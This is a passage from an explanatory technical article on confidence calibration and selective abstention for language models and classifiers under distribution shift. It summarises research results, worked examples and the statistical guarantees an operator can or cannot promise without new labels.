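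The assumption is more plausible when the same kinds of prompt appear in different proportions. For example, a company's support line may get more billing questions in January, but the questions themselves are like those in the source data.

### Confidence from agreement

Language models usually generate tokens partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. An answer's self-consistency is the probability that a new, independent response gives the same answer. A team can estimate it without labels, but sampling 100 responses to every question takes a lot of compute.

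Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, propose a cheaper method called BASC:

1. Collect unlabelled questions and have the model answer each one twice. Record a 1 if the two answers match and a 0 if they don't. For free-text answers, a second model checks whether each answer implies the other.
2. Compute a score from the first response alone. This can be the average probability of its tokens. It can also come from a small model that predicts matches from the language model's internal state, trained on a separate set of questions.
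3. Fit a step function that never decreases from the scores to the 1s and 0s. This is isotonic regression.
4. In deployment, generate one response, compute its score, and read its confidence off the step function.

A single pair of answers gives little information about one question, but pairs can be pooled across many questions with similar scores. If the two answers match on 70 of 100 such questions, the average self-consistency of those questions is about 70%.

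Zollo and colleagues prove that BASC's confidence approaches the average self-consistency of answers with that confidence as the number of questions, n, grows. The upper bound on the error shrinks roughly as n^(−1/6), so halving it takes at least 64 times as many questions. The proof holds for any distribution of questions, but it requires the questions used for fitting and those met in deployment to come from the same distribution.

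It covers only calibration to the model's own consistency. At any reported confidence c,

|accuracy − c| ≤ |average self-consistency − c| + |accuracy − average self-consistency|.

BASC reduces the first term on the right. Suppose a model has learned an outdated drug dose and repeats it in 95% of its responses. BASC can correctly predict this rate, but those answers are all wrong, and unlabelled questions cannot reveal the error.

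The researchers tested nine reasoning models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. These models write out intermediate steps before answering. The researchers fitted BASC on 400 questions at a time. The table gives ECE against the true answers. For the "other data" columns, they fitted BASC on questions from a different data set. AUROC is the probability that a correct answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one, and it was measured without this shift.

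| Confidence | Maths | General questions | Maths, other data | General questions, other data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 10.2% | 29.3% | 10.1% | 29.0% | 0.66 |
| Stated by the model | 13.5% | 40.1% | 13.5% | 39.8% | 0.64 |
| BASC, token probability | 4.5% | 9.4% | 14.0% | 18.0% | 0.65 |
| BASC, learned score | 4.6% | 11.9% | 9.5% | 15.7% | 0.69 |
| 100 samples per question | 3.7% | 14.4% | 3.5% | 14.1% | 0.84 |

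BASC cuts the ECE of token probabilities by more than half when it is fitted on questions from the same data set as the test questions. When it is fitted on other data, the version based on token probabilities does worse on maths than no correction. BASC needs no labelled source data, so a team can often avoid this loss by fitting it directly on unlabelled target questions. Once the team has collected a few hundred of these, the left-hand columns are the relevant ones.

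With 100 samples, the estimate of self-consistency in the last row is nearly exact, yet the ECE on general questions is still 14%. More sampling would not reduce this error, because it comes from the difference between how often the model's answers agree and how often they are correct.

BASC also works when probabilities are hidden. A version that used an external model to embed the question and response had an average ECE of 8.3%, the same as the learned score in the table.

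### When agreeing answers are wrong

Agreement was a much poorer guide to correctness on harder questions. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 responses from three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Fifty-three people on a graduate computer science course collected the responses, sampling 50 for each question. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions with four options, and AIME, a mathematics competition. Agreement here is the share of the 50 responses that give the most common answer. The table gives the GPQA results.

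| Model | Average agreement | Most common answer correct | Questions with at least 80% agreement | Wrong among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 76% | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82% | 52% | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step | 79% | 58% | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89% | 48% | 77% | 48% |

The largest model's answers agreed with each other most often, but they were no more accurate than the mini version's. A calibrator that perfectly predicted this agreement would give an average confidence of 89% to answers that are right 48% of the time, so its expected calibration error (ECE) would be at least 41 percentage points.

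Agreement still correlated with correctness for every model on both tests, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59. It also saved computation, because stopping once the responses had clearly converged took 60% fewer samples on average and left the error rate unchanged.

Some of the agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 GPQA questions, the mini model's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, and it kept the same answer across orders on only 35% of questions. The sample is small, but the result shows that a model can repeatedly choose "C" for reasons unrelated to that option's content.

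Asking a model from another company is only a partial check. On 14 questions that both GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 got wrong, the two models chose the same wrong option 10 times. Chance would produce about five matches, given how often each model chose each wrong option. Some GPQA questions may also have a wrong answer key, which would make two correct models look as if they shared an error.

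The audit and the BASC experiments are compatible. BASC's models reasoned before answering and were mostly tested on easier questions, while Ding did not test open reasoning models and used models that are now old. Together they suggest that agreement is a reasonable substitute for labels on questions a model usually gets right, but a dangerous one where it consistently gives the same wrong answers. A shift towards harder questions can make these repeated errors more common without lowering agreement.

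### Guessing and stated confidence

Current models differ widely in how often they guess. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, by the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, describes the firm's AA-Omniscience test, in which models answer 3,000 private, open-ended factual questions without tools. The test's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model doesn't answer correctly.

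Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that this rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives October figures of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

These rates are the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly. Carbon answered 58% of questions correctly and gave wrong answers to about 11% of the other 42%, or 4.6% of the total. Its answer rate was therefore about 63% and its selective risk about 7%. Argon answered 48% correctly, with an answer rate of about 50% and a selective risk of about 4%. Carbon had the higher guessing rate, but it answered more questions correctly.

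ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tested stated confidence instead. They asked 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions and had each model give a probability that its answer was right. Some questions were unknowable without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Guessing at random with a stated confidence of 25% gives a Brier score of 0.1875, and lower is better.

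| Model | Brier score | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 | 76% | 6.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 | 83% | 8.6% |
| One human volunteer | 0.105 | 71% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5, standard effort | 0.117 | 77% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.213 | 69% | 19.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 | 55% | 34.4% |

Five of the 15 models scored worse than they would have by guessing at random and reporting their true chance of being right, although all five were right more than half the time. The best models' results show that stated confidence can be informative even when a provider hides the probabilities.

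Each test uses one set of questions, with no source data to calibrate on and no separate target data, so neither measures shift. A low guessing rate on factual questions is therefore weak evidence about how a model will behave on a company's own documents or in another language.

### When the provider changes the model

An update can change a model's results considerably in these tests. The guessing rate rose from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. In ConfidenceBench, the ECE of stated confidence fell from 16.9% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 11.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 9.6% for Sonnet 4.6. Even an improvement makes an old correction wrong, because a temperature or threshold fitted to an overconfident version will overcorrect a better-calibrated one.

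A model can also behave differently under the same name. Companies that host open models sometimes store the weights at lower precision or limit the length of answers to save money. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) compared 103 hosted versions of six open models with copies the firm ran itself, and found that 24 of the hosted versions were significantly less accurate.

A monitor that tracks only the prompts cannot detect such changes, but a team can detect many of them without labels by regularly running a fixed set of prompts. Since the prompts stay the same, a lasting change in the answers, beyond the usual randomness, must come from the model or the way the provider runs it.

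The labelled source questions also remain useful, because their right answers don't depend on the model. After an update, the team can run them again, grade the new answers and recompute the scores and thresholds. The team can keep importance weights based on a separate embedding model, since they depend only on the prompts. The team also needs to record which model version produced each answer. The people who collected the responses for Ding didn't record this, so nobody can check whether repeated runs used the same version of GPT-4.1.

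## Can a deployed model abstain safely without new labels?

An operator who lets a model abstain wants a low selective risk, the error rate among the cases the model answers. Neither valid prediction sets nor good average calibration guarantees this.

Suppose a classifier's prediction sets contain the true class for 90% of target inputs, and the model answers only when the set has exactly one class, which happens for half the inputs. In the worst case, the 10% of sets that omit the true class all have one class, so 0.10 ÷ 0.50 = 20% of the model's answers are wrong. Omissions do tend to occur in single-class sets, because a set with many classes is less likely to leave out the true one.

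Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, tried this rule on language models that choose from a list of options. The rule exceeded its 10% limit on selective risk in 9 to 14 of 27 tests under shift.

Average calibration can mislead in a similar way. In the earlier example of a two-class model rescaled to match its target accuracy, half the predictions had a confidence of 0.78, but only 70% of them were correct. If that model answers only when its confidence is at least 0.75, the team will expect 22% of the answers to be wrong, but 30% will be.

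### Why a threshold tuned on the source drifts

Suppose the animal app is wrong on 4% of day images and 25% of night images, and its owner accepts a selective risk of up to 10%. When night images are 20% of traffic, the app can answer everything, because 8.2% of its answers are wrong. If night images rise to half the traffic, 14.5% of its answers are wrong, even though it is as accurate as before on each type of image.

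Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, measured this kind of drift in BERT, an early language model. They trained it on SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages, and tested it on five mixtures, each half SQuAD questions and half questions from a different collection. At a confidence of 0.6, the model was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD questions and 45% of the time on the others. If both kinds were equally common at that confidence, its accuracy there would be about 62.5%, so it would look well calibrated despite being underconfident on SQuAD questions and overconfident on the others.

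With a single threshold, the model therefore answers too many unfamiliar questions and declines familiar ones that it would probably get right. To get 80% of its answers right, it could answer only 48% of the questions, while a perfect ranking of its answers would have allowed 75%.

Kamath and colleagues then trained a second model to predict BERT's errors from its five highest probabilities and the lengths of the passage and the answer. Training this model on labelled examples from SQuAD alone raised the answer rate to 54%. Adding examples from a third collection, neither source nor target, raised it to 56%. All these answer rates use the best threshold, chosen with target labels. They measure how well each score ranks answers, but a team that had to fix its threshold in advance could do worse.

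Label shift can also change the error rate of answers given above a fixed threshold. Suppose the clinic gives automatic answers only when confidence is at least 90%. At a prevalence of 10%, it tells patients who test negative that they are healthy, and 2.4% of these answers are wrong. If the prevalence rises to 40%, 12.9% are wrong. EM prior correction would lower the confidence to 87% for negative results and raise it to 84% for positive ones, so the clinic would stop giving automatic answers. That is correct at this threshold, but doctors would have to see every patient.

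Whether a model should abstain also depends on what handles the cases it declines. In *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) prove that a small model should pass a case to a larger one if the larger model's chance of being right is higher by more than the penalty for using it. The small model's confidence is enough to make this decision if the larger model is equally likely to be right on every case.

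One experiment used CIFAR-100 with a shift in class frequency. In the training data, 50 or 75 of the 100 classes had a tenth as many images as the rest, but all classes were equally common in the test data. The larger network coped better with the rare classes. A rule that learned to predict where the larger network would do better outperformed the confidence threshold, and its advantage was clearer than without the shift.

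The same comparison applies when the model passes a case to a person. An analyst cannot identify the ground in a satellite image that shows only cloud, so passing on the image takes up their time without producing a better answer.

### Rejecting single inputs

If a model can abstain, some guarantees are possible even when the target inputs are completely different from the source inputs. For example, suppose a disorder is present whenever a blood measurement lies between two unknown limits. The labelled patients with the disorder have values from 4.1 to 5.9, and the nearest healthy patients have values of 3.0 and 7.0. Every pair of limits that fits these patients gives the same answer except between 3.0 and 4.1 and between 5.9 and 7.0. A model that abstains in these two gaps makes no mistakes, however common such values become.

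Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, turn this idea into a general algorithm called Rejectron:

1. Train a classifier on the labelled source data.
2. Look for another rule of the same type that agrees with the classifier on the source inputs but disagrees with it on many target inputs.
3. Decline every input on which the two disagree.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on the remaining inputs until no such rule is left.

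As with D3M, the argument depends on the true labelling rule being among those searched. If the classifier still made many mistakes on the target inputs it answers, step 2 would find a suitable rule. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

(share of source inputs declined) + (share of target inputs answered wrongly) ≤ ε.

With n labelled source inputs and n unlabelled target inputs, ε shrinks roughly as √(d/n), where d measures how flexible the type of rule is.

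This guarantee holds only if the same rule determines the labels in both source and target, and the team knows a class of rules that includes it. This is stricter than covariate shift, which allows two cases with the same input to have different labels. If even the best rule in the class is wrong on a share η of cases, no method can guarantee that the error and rejection rates sum to less than a constant multiple of √η. For η = 1%, √η is 10%.

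The guarantee also limits errors as a share of all target inputs, including those the model declines to answer. If ε is 2% and the model answers a quarter of the target inputs, up to 8% of its answers may be wrong.

The limit on how often the model abstains is guaranteed only for source inputs. Kalai and Kanade (2021) explain in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* that no method can guarantee few abstentions on target inputs in general, because the source and target distributions may not overlap. The abstention rate on target inputs is at most the rate on source inputs plus the total variation distance between the two distributions.

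Kalai and Kanade also give an algorithm that has the same guarantee and is easier to build from ordinary classifiers. It groups inputs by predicted class, trains classifiers within each group to recognise inputs that clearly come from the target, and abstains on those inputs.

These guarantees are probably too weak to be useful for large neural networks. Such networks can fit the source data in so many ways that, for almost any unfamiliar input, at least one of them would disagree with the deployed model. A complete search for disagreements would therefore lead the model to abstain on nearly everything unlike the source data. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) instead uses Rejectron's idea to raise an alarm, which an operator could use to decide when to abstain.

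*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends the approach to sequences of actions, such as driving. The system learns from recordings of an expert in both the source and the target, but the target recordings include only the situations encountered, not the expert's actions. In deployment, the system compares its next action with those of several alternative policies that also fit the source recordings, and stops at the first disagreement. If the expert's policy is among those considered, the system rarely stops in the source, and in the target it does nearly as well as the expert until it stops. The guarantee excludes any harm after that point, so it is useful only where stopping is safe.

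### Rejecting the whole target sample

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, study algorithms that accept or reject a whole target sample. Such an algorithm receives labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs. It must satisfy two conditions, each with high probability:

- If it accepts, its classifier has an error rate of at most ε on the target.
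- If the target inputs have the same distribution as the source inputs, it accepts.

Without the second condition, an algorithm could meet the first by always rejecting.

One of their tests is for classes separated by a straight boundary through the centre of the data. The source labels leave the boundary's position uncertain only within a narrow wedge, and the test counts how many target inputs fall inside it. The test accepts if few do, even if the target inputs otherwise differ greatly from the source inputs. It can therefore accept a harmless shift that an ordinary two-sample test would detect.

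The first condition again assumes that one rule of a known type gives the correct labels in both source and target. If no such rule exists, let λ be the smallest sum of source error and target error that a single rule of that type can achieve. For example, if the best rule is wrong on 1% of source cases and 9% of target cases, λ is 10%. Klivans and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee a target error below a constant multiple of λ. A team cannot calculate λ without target labels, so a concept shift can make the guarantee worthless without the team noticing.

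Their efficient algorithms cover simple rules, such as straight boundaries and small decision trees, and require the source inputs to follow a known distribution, such as a normal distribution. Accepting or rejecting the whole sample at once can also be wasteful. If 15% of an app's images come from thermal cameras, the algorithm may reject every image, while a method that rejects inputs individually could still answer the other 85%.

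### Promising both a low error rate and a minimum answer rate

A model can satisfy almost any limit on selective risk by answering only a few easy cases. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, therefore require that, on the target, at most a fraction α of the model's answers are wrong and the model answers at least a fraction β of the inputs. Their procedure either returns a threshold that meets both requirements with a stated confidence or returns none. It assumes covariate shift and a known upper limit on the importance weights.

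The animal app shows why these promises are hard to keep together. Suppose its owner sets α at 10%, half the target images are night images, and the app's confidence cannot separate right answers from wrong ones among images of the same type. The app should first answer all the day images, which make up 50% of traffic and have a 4% error rate. It can then add night images, which have a 25% error rate, until the overall error rate reaches 10%. This happens when it answers 40% of the night images, or 20% of traffic, because (0.5 × 4% + 0.2 × 25%) ÷ 0.7 = 10%. The owner can therefore promise an answer rate of at most 70%.

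The team can check the answer rate using only unlabelled target images, because whether the app answers depends on its confidence, not on the true label. They run the app on these images and count how many it answers, without using importance weights.

Checking the selective risk requires labels, which come from the source. The procedure averages the following quantity over the labelled source images, counting declined images as zero:

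importance weight × (1 if the answer is wrong, 0 if it is right, minus α).

The selective risk on the target is below α exactly when the true average is negative. As before, the weight is 0.625 for a day image and 2.5 for a night image. If the app answers all the day images and 30% of the night images, the average is 0.5 × (0.04 − 0.10) + 0.15 × (0.25 − 0.10) = −0.0075. The procedure must establish with confidence that this small number is below zero.

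Suppose the owner promises an answer rate of 60% and uses this threshold, at which the model answers 65% of the time. With known weights, one candidate threshold and a 5% error allowance for each check, the team needs about 4,400 labelled source images for an even chance of passing the risk check, and about 250 unlabelled target images for the same chance of passing the answer-rate check. If the owner promises 65% and uses a threshold at which the model answers 67.5% of the time, the team needs about 20,000 labelled and 950 unlabelled images.

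Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Let s be the gap between the highest achievable answer rate and the promised one. Let κ be the amount by which the error rate of the cases nearest the limit exceeds α, which is 15 percentage points for the app's night images. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the procedure needs

β ÷ (κs)² labelled source examples and β ÷ s² unlabelled target examples.

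Halving the gap therefore roughly quadruples both requirements. More unlabelled data doesn't make up for a lack of labelled data, because the unlabelled images contain no information about which answers are wrong.

### What happened in simulations

Liu and colleagues tested the procedure in 1,024 simulated settings, with at least 1,000 runs of each. One version used the true weights. The other divided the inputs into groups fixed in advance, assumed a constant weight within each group, and estimated those weights from the data, allowing for errors in the estimates. The researchers compared both versions with methods that do not guarantee the two promises together. The table gives the number of settings in which each method certified a threshold, and the number in which a promise failed significantly more often than the 5% allowed.

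| Method | Settings certified | Settings with too many broken promises |
|---|---|---|
| True weights | 583 | 0 |
| Estimated weights | 8 | 0 |
| Limit on selective risk only | 112 | 108 |
| Weighted conformal prediction | 40 | 40 |
| Estimates without safety margins | 1,024 | 662 |

Neither version of the procedure violated its guarantee in any run. But the version with estimated weights certified no threshold in at least 575 settings where the version with true weights could certify one. In one setting, the version with true weights always certified a threshold once it had about 16,000 examples, while the version with estimated weights needed about a million. Dividing the inputs into more groups made certification less likely. With about a million examples, the procedure certified a threshold in every run with 4 groups, in 72% of runs with 8, and in none with 16.

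With fewer groups, the weight is less likely to be constant within each one. In another simulation, Liu and colleagues let the weights vary within groups so that the harder inputs became more common. The version with estimated weights then certified thresholds that violated the guarantees, and the unlabelled inputs showed no sign of the failure.

### Why the procedure refused on news questions

Liu and colleagues also tested the procedure on a real shift, from SQuAD to NewsQA (questions about news articles), using the language models Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They required a selective risk of at most 10% and an answer rate of at least 60%. The procedure refused in all 1,000 runs for each model because no threshold passed the risk check.

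The researchers then used the NewsQA labels to check what share of questions each model could have answered at a given selective risk. At 10% risk, Llama could have answered about 5% and DeepSeek about 21%. Even at 20% risk, DeepSeek could have answered only about 53%. The refusals were therefore correct. The operator needed a better model or a weaker guarantee, because more data would not have helped.

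An operator could not have known from the refusals alone that the promises were unachievable, because the version with estimated weights also refuses in most settings where they are achievable. But certifying without safety margins was worse. For Llama, a method without them certified a threshold in 99.9% of runs, and about 28% of the resulting answers were wrong.

### Why no procedure works for every bounded shift

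Assuming only that no input is more than, say, twice as common in the target as in the source does not remove the need to choose groups. Liu and colleagues prove this for every sample size, with a construction that uses a 50% limit on selective risk and a 50% minimum answer rate.

The main part of the construction divides a range of inputs into many pairs of tiny regions. The two regions in a pair are equally common in the source, but the model is wrong on, for example, 70% of inputs in one and 30% in the other. In the target, one region becomes 1.5 times as common and the other half as common. If the harder region always becomes more common, the error rate in each pair rises to 60%, and no threshold can meet both guarantees. If the easier region always becomes more common, the error rate falls to 40%, and a threshold can meet both with a margin.

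To tell these cases apart, a team needs labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs from the same pair. With 100 of each and a million pairs, the chance of even one match is about 1%. The construction uses smaller regions for larger samples. Any procedure that reliably refuses in the first case must therefore usually refuse in the second too.

Real shifts are unlikely to follow such a pattern. But as with the thin stripes described earlier, a team that doesn't know the weights can rule it out only by assuming that the weights have a simple form.

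### What labelled batches change

Saeed and colleagues' system, SHIFT-JEV, avoids this problem because it receives labelled data. It is designed for a language model that faces a series of different conditions, called regimes, such as new products or new kinds of customer request. A batch of labelled cases may arrive after each regime.

The system gives every decision a risk score, based on signals such as the model's confidence and, for the smallest model tested, whether its answer changes when the options are reordered. It splits the labelled cases in two and uses one half to fit the score and propose thresholds. It tests these thresholds on the other half, from strictest to most permissive. A threshold passes if an upper confidence limit on its selective risk is below the target. Testing stops at the first failure, and the system uses the last threshold that passed.

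For example, with a target error rate of 10% and 90% confidence, a threshold at which the model answers 100 of the test cases passes if at most five answers are wrong. If the model answers fewer than 22, the threshold cannot pass even with no wrong answers. The guarantee requires no importance weights or assumptions about the kind of shift. It covers only later cases from the same regime, and it limits the error rate but does not ensure a minimum answer rate.

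When an input resembles no known regime, the system uses a stricter threshold, but Saeed and colleagues acknowledge that no guarantee is possible for such inputs. They tested thresholds certified on the original data and two labelled shifts to see how often they failed on new shifts. Selective risk exceeded 10% in 3 to 5 of 27 tests with the learned risk score, and in 5 to 15 with ordinary confidence and the same certification method. As in the experiments by Kamath and colleagues, labelled examples of other shifts seem to help, but the operator still cannot tell whether the threshold fails on the current shift.

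### The load on people

When a model abstains, people have to handle the cases it declines, often just after the model has become less reliable. Suppose the animal app receives 10,000 images a day. Before the shift, it could answer all of them within the 10% limit. After the shift, it must decline at least 3,000 a day to stay within that limit, and at the threshold where it answers 65% of images, it declines 3,500.

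The minimum answer rate should therefore depend on how many cases people can review. If staff can review 4,000 images a day, the app must answer at least 60%, which is achievable. If they can review only 2,000, it must answer at least 80%, which is above the 70% maximum. The owner must then hire more staff, improve the app, accept more errors or leave some images unanswered. If the staff rush through the extra images, they may also make more errors.

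An operator who stops all automatic answers after an alarm needs even more spare staff capacity. If a false alarm occurred every ten days, for example, staff would have to handle a full day's traffic each time.

The declined cases may also come mainly from one group of users. At the threshold where the app answers 65% of images, it answers every day image and declines 70% of the night images, so people who use it at night get much slower service. Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using their method where the training data underrepresent some of the people the model will serve, as with face classifiers that are much less accurate on dark skin. They recommend collecting more diverse data or, in some cases, not using machine learning at all.

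### When only declined cases get labels

Staff who review declined cases produce labels, but an error rate calculated from these labels alone can be misleading. In the example, they cover 3,500 night images a day, and the app would have been wrong on 25% of them. A team that took 25% as the app's overall error rate would be too pessimistic, because the rate is 14.5% across all images and 8.8% among those the app answers.

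These labels can also hide a rise in the app's errors. Suppose animals that the app doesn't recognise begin to appear in daylight, and the app's error rate on day images rises from 4% to 12%. Its selective risk then rises from 8.8% to 15%, well above the limit. The app answers every day image, so the staff never review one, and the error rate measured from their labels stays at 25%.

Labels from declined cases are therefore not enough to justify lowering the threshold. If the app would have been wrong on fewer than 10% of the images it declined, answering those too would keep its selective risk within the limit, but only if the risk was already within it. This cannot be checked from the labels, because they include none of the cases the app answered. Importance weighting cannot fix this, because no declined case represents the inputs the app always answers.

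The remedy is to review a random sample of the answered cases, including the most confident ones. If staff check 1% of the app's 6,500 daily answers, they will have 325 labels after five days. The share of wrong answers in this sample estimates the selective risk directly, with a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. The team can estimate the error rate over all images by counting each checked answer 100 times and each declined image once. This audit assumes nothing about the kind of shift, but a separate guarantee for each class would need many more labels.

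### What an operator can promise

An operator can always measure the current answer rate from unlabelled inputs. The table shows what else the operator can guarantee about the target under each assumption.

| Assumption | Possible promise |
|---|---|
| None about how labels relate to inputs | No useful limit on selective risk |
| Label shift, with reliable estimates of the class weights | An estimated selective risk, from source errors reweighted by class |
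| Covariate shift, with only an upper limit on the weights | No procedure can reliably certify both promises whenever they are achievable |
| Covariate shift, with known weights | A limit on selective risk and a minimum answer rate, or a refusal |
| Covariate shift, with weights constant within groups fixed in advance | The same, but with far more data and more frequent refusals |
| One labelling rule of a known type, with single inputs rejected | Few wrong answers as a share of all target inputs, but no minimum answer rate |
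| One labelling rule of a known type, with whole samples rejected | A low error rate on every sample accepted |
| Later cases come from the same distribution as a labelled target batch | A limit on selective risk for those cases |

Anyone who makes a promise about a model without new labels should state the assumption behind it. The app's owner could say, "If day and night images are each like those we tested, then with 90% confidence the app will answer at least 60% of images, and at most 10% of its answers will be wrong." The new animals in daylight would break that assumption, and the owner would discover this only by checking some of the app's answers.
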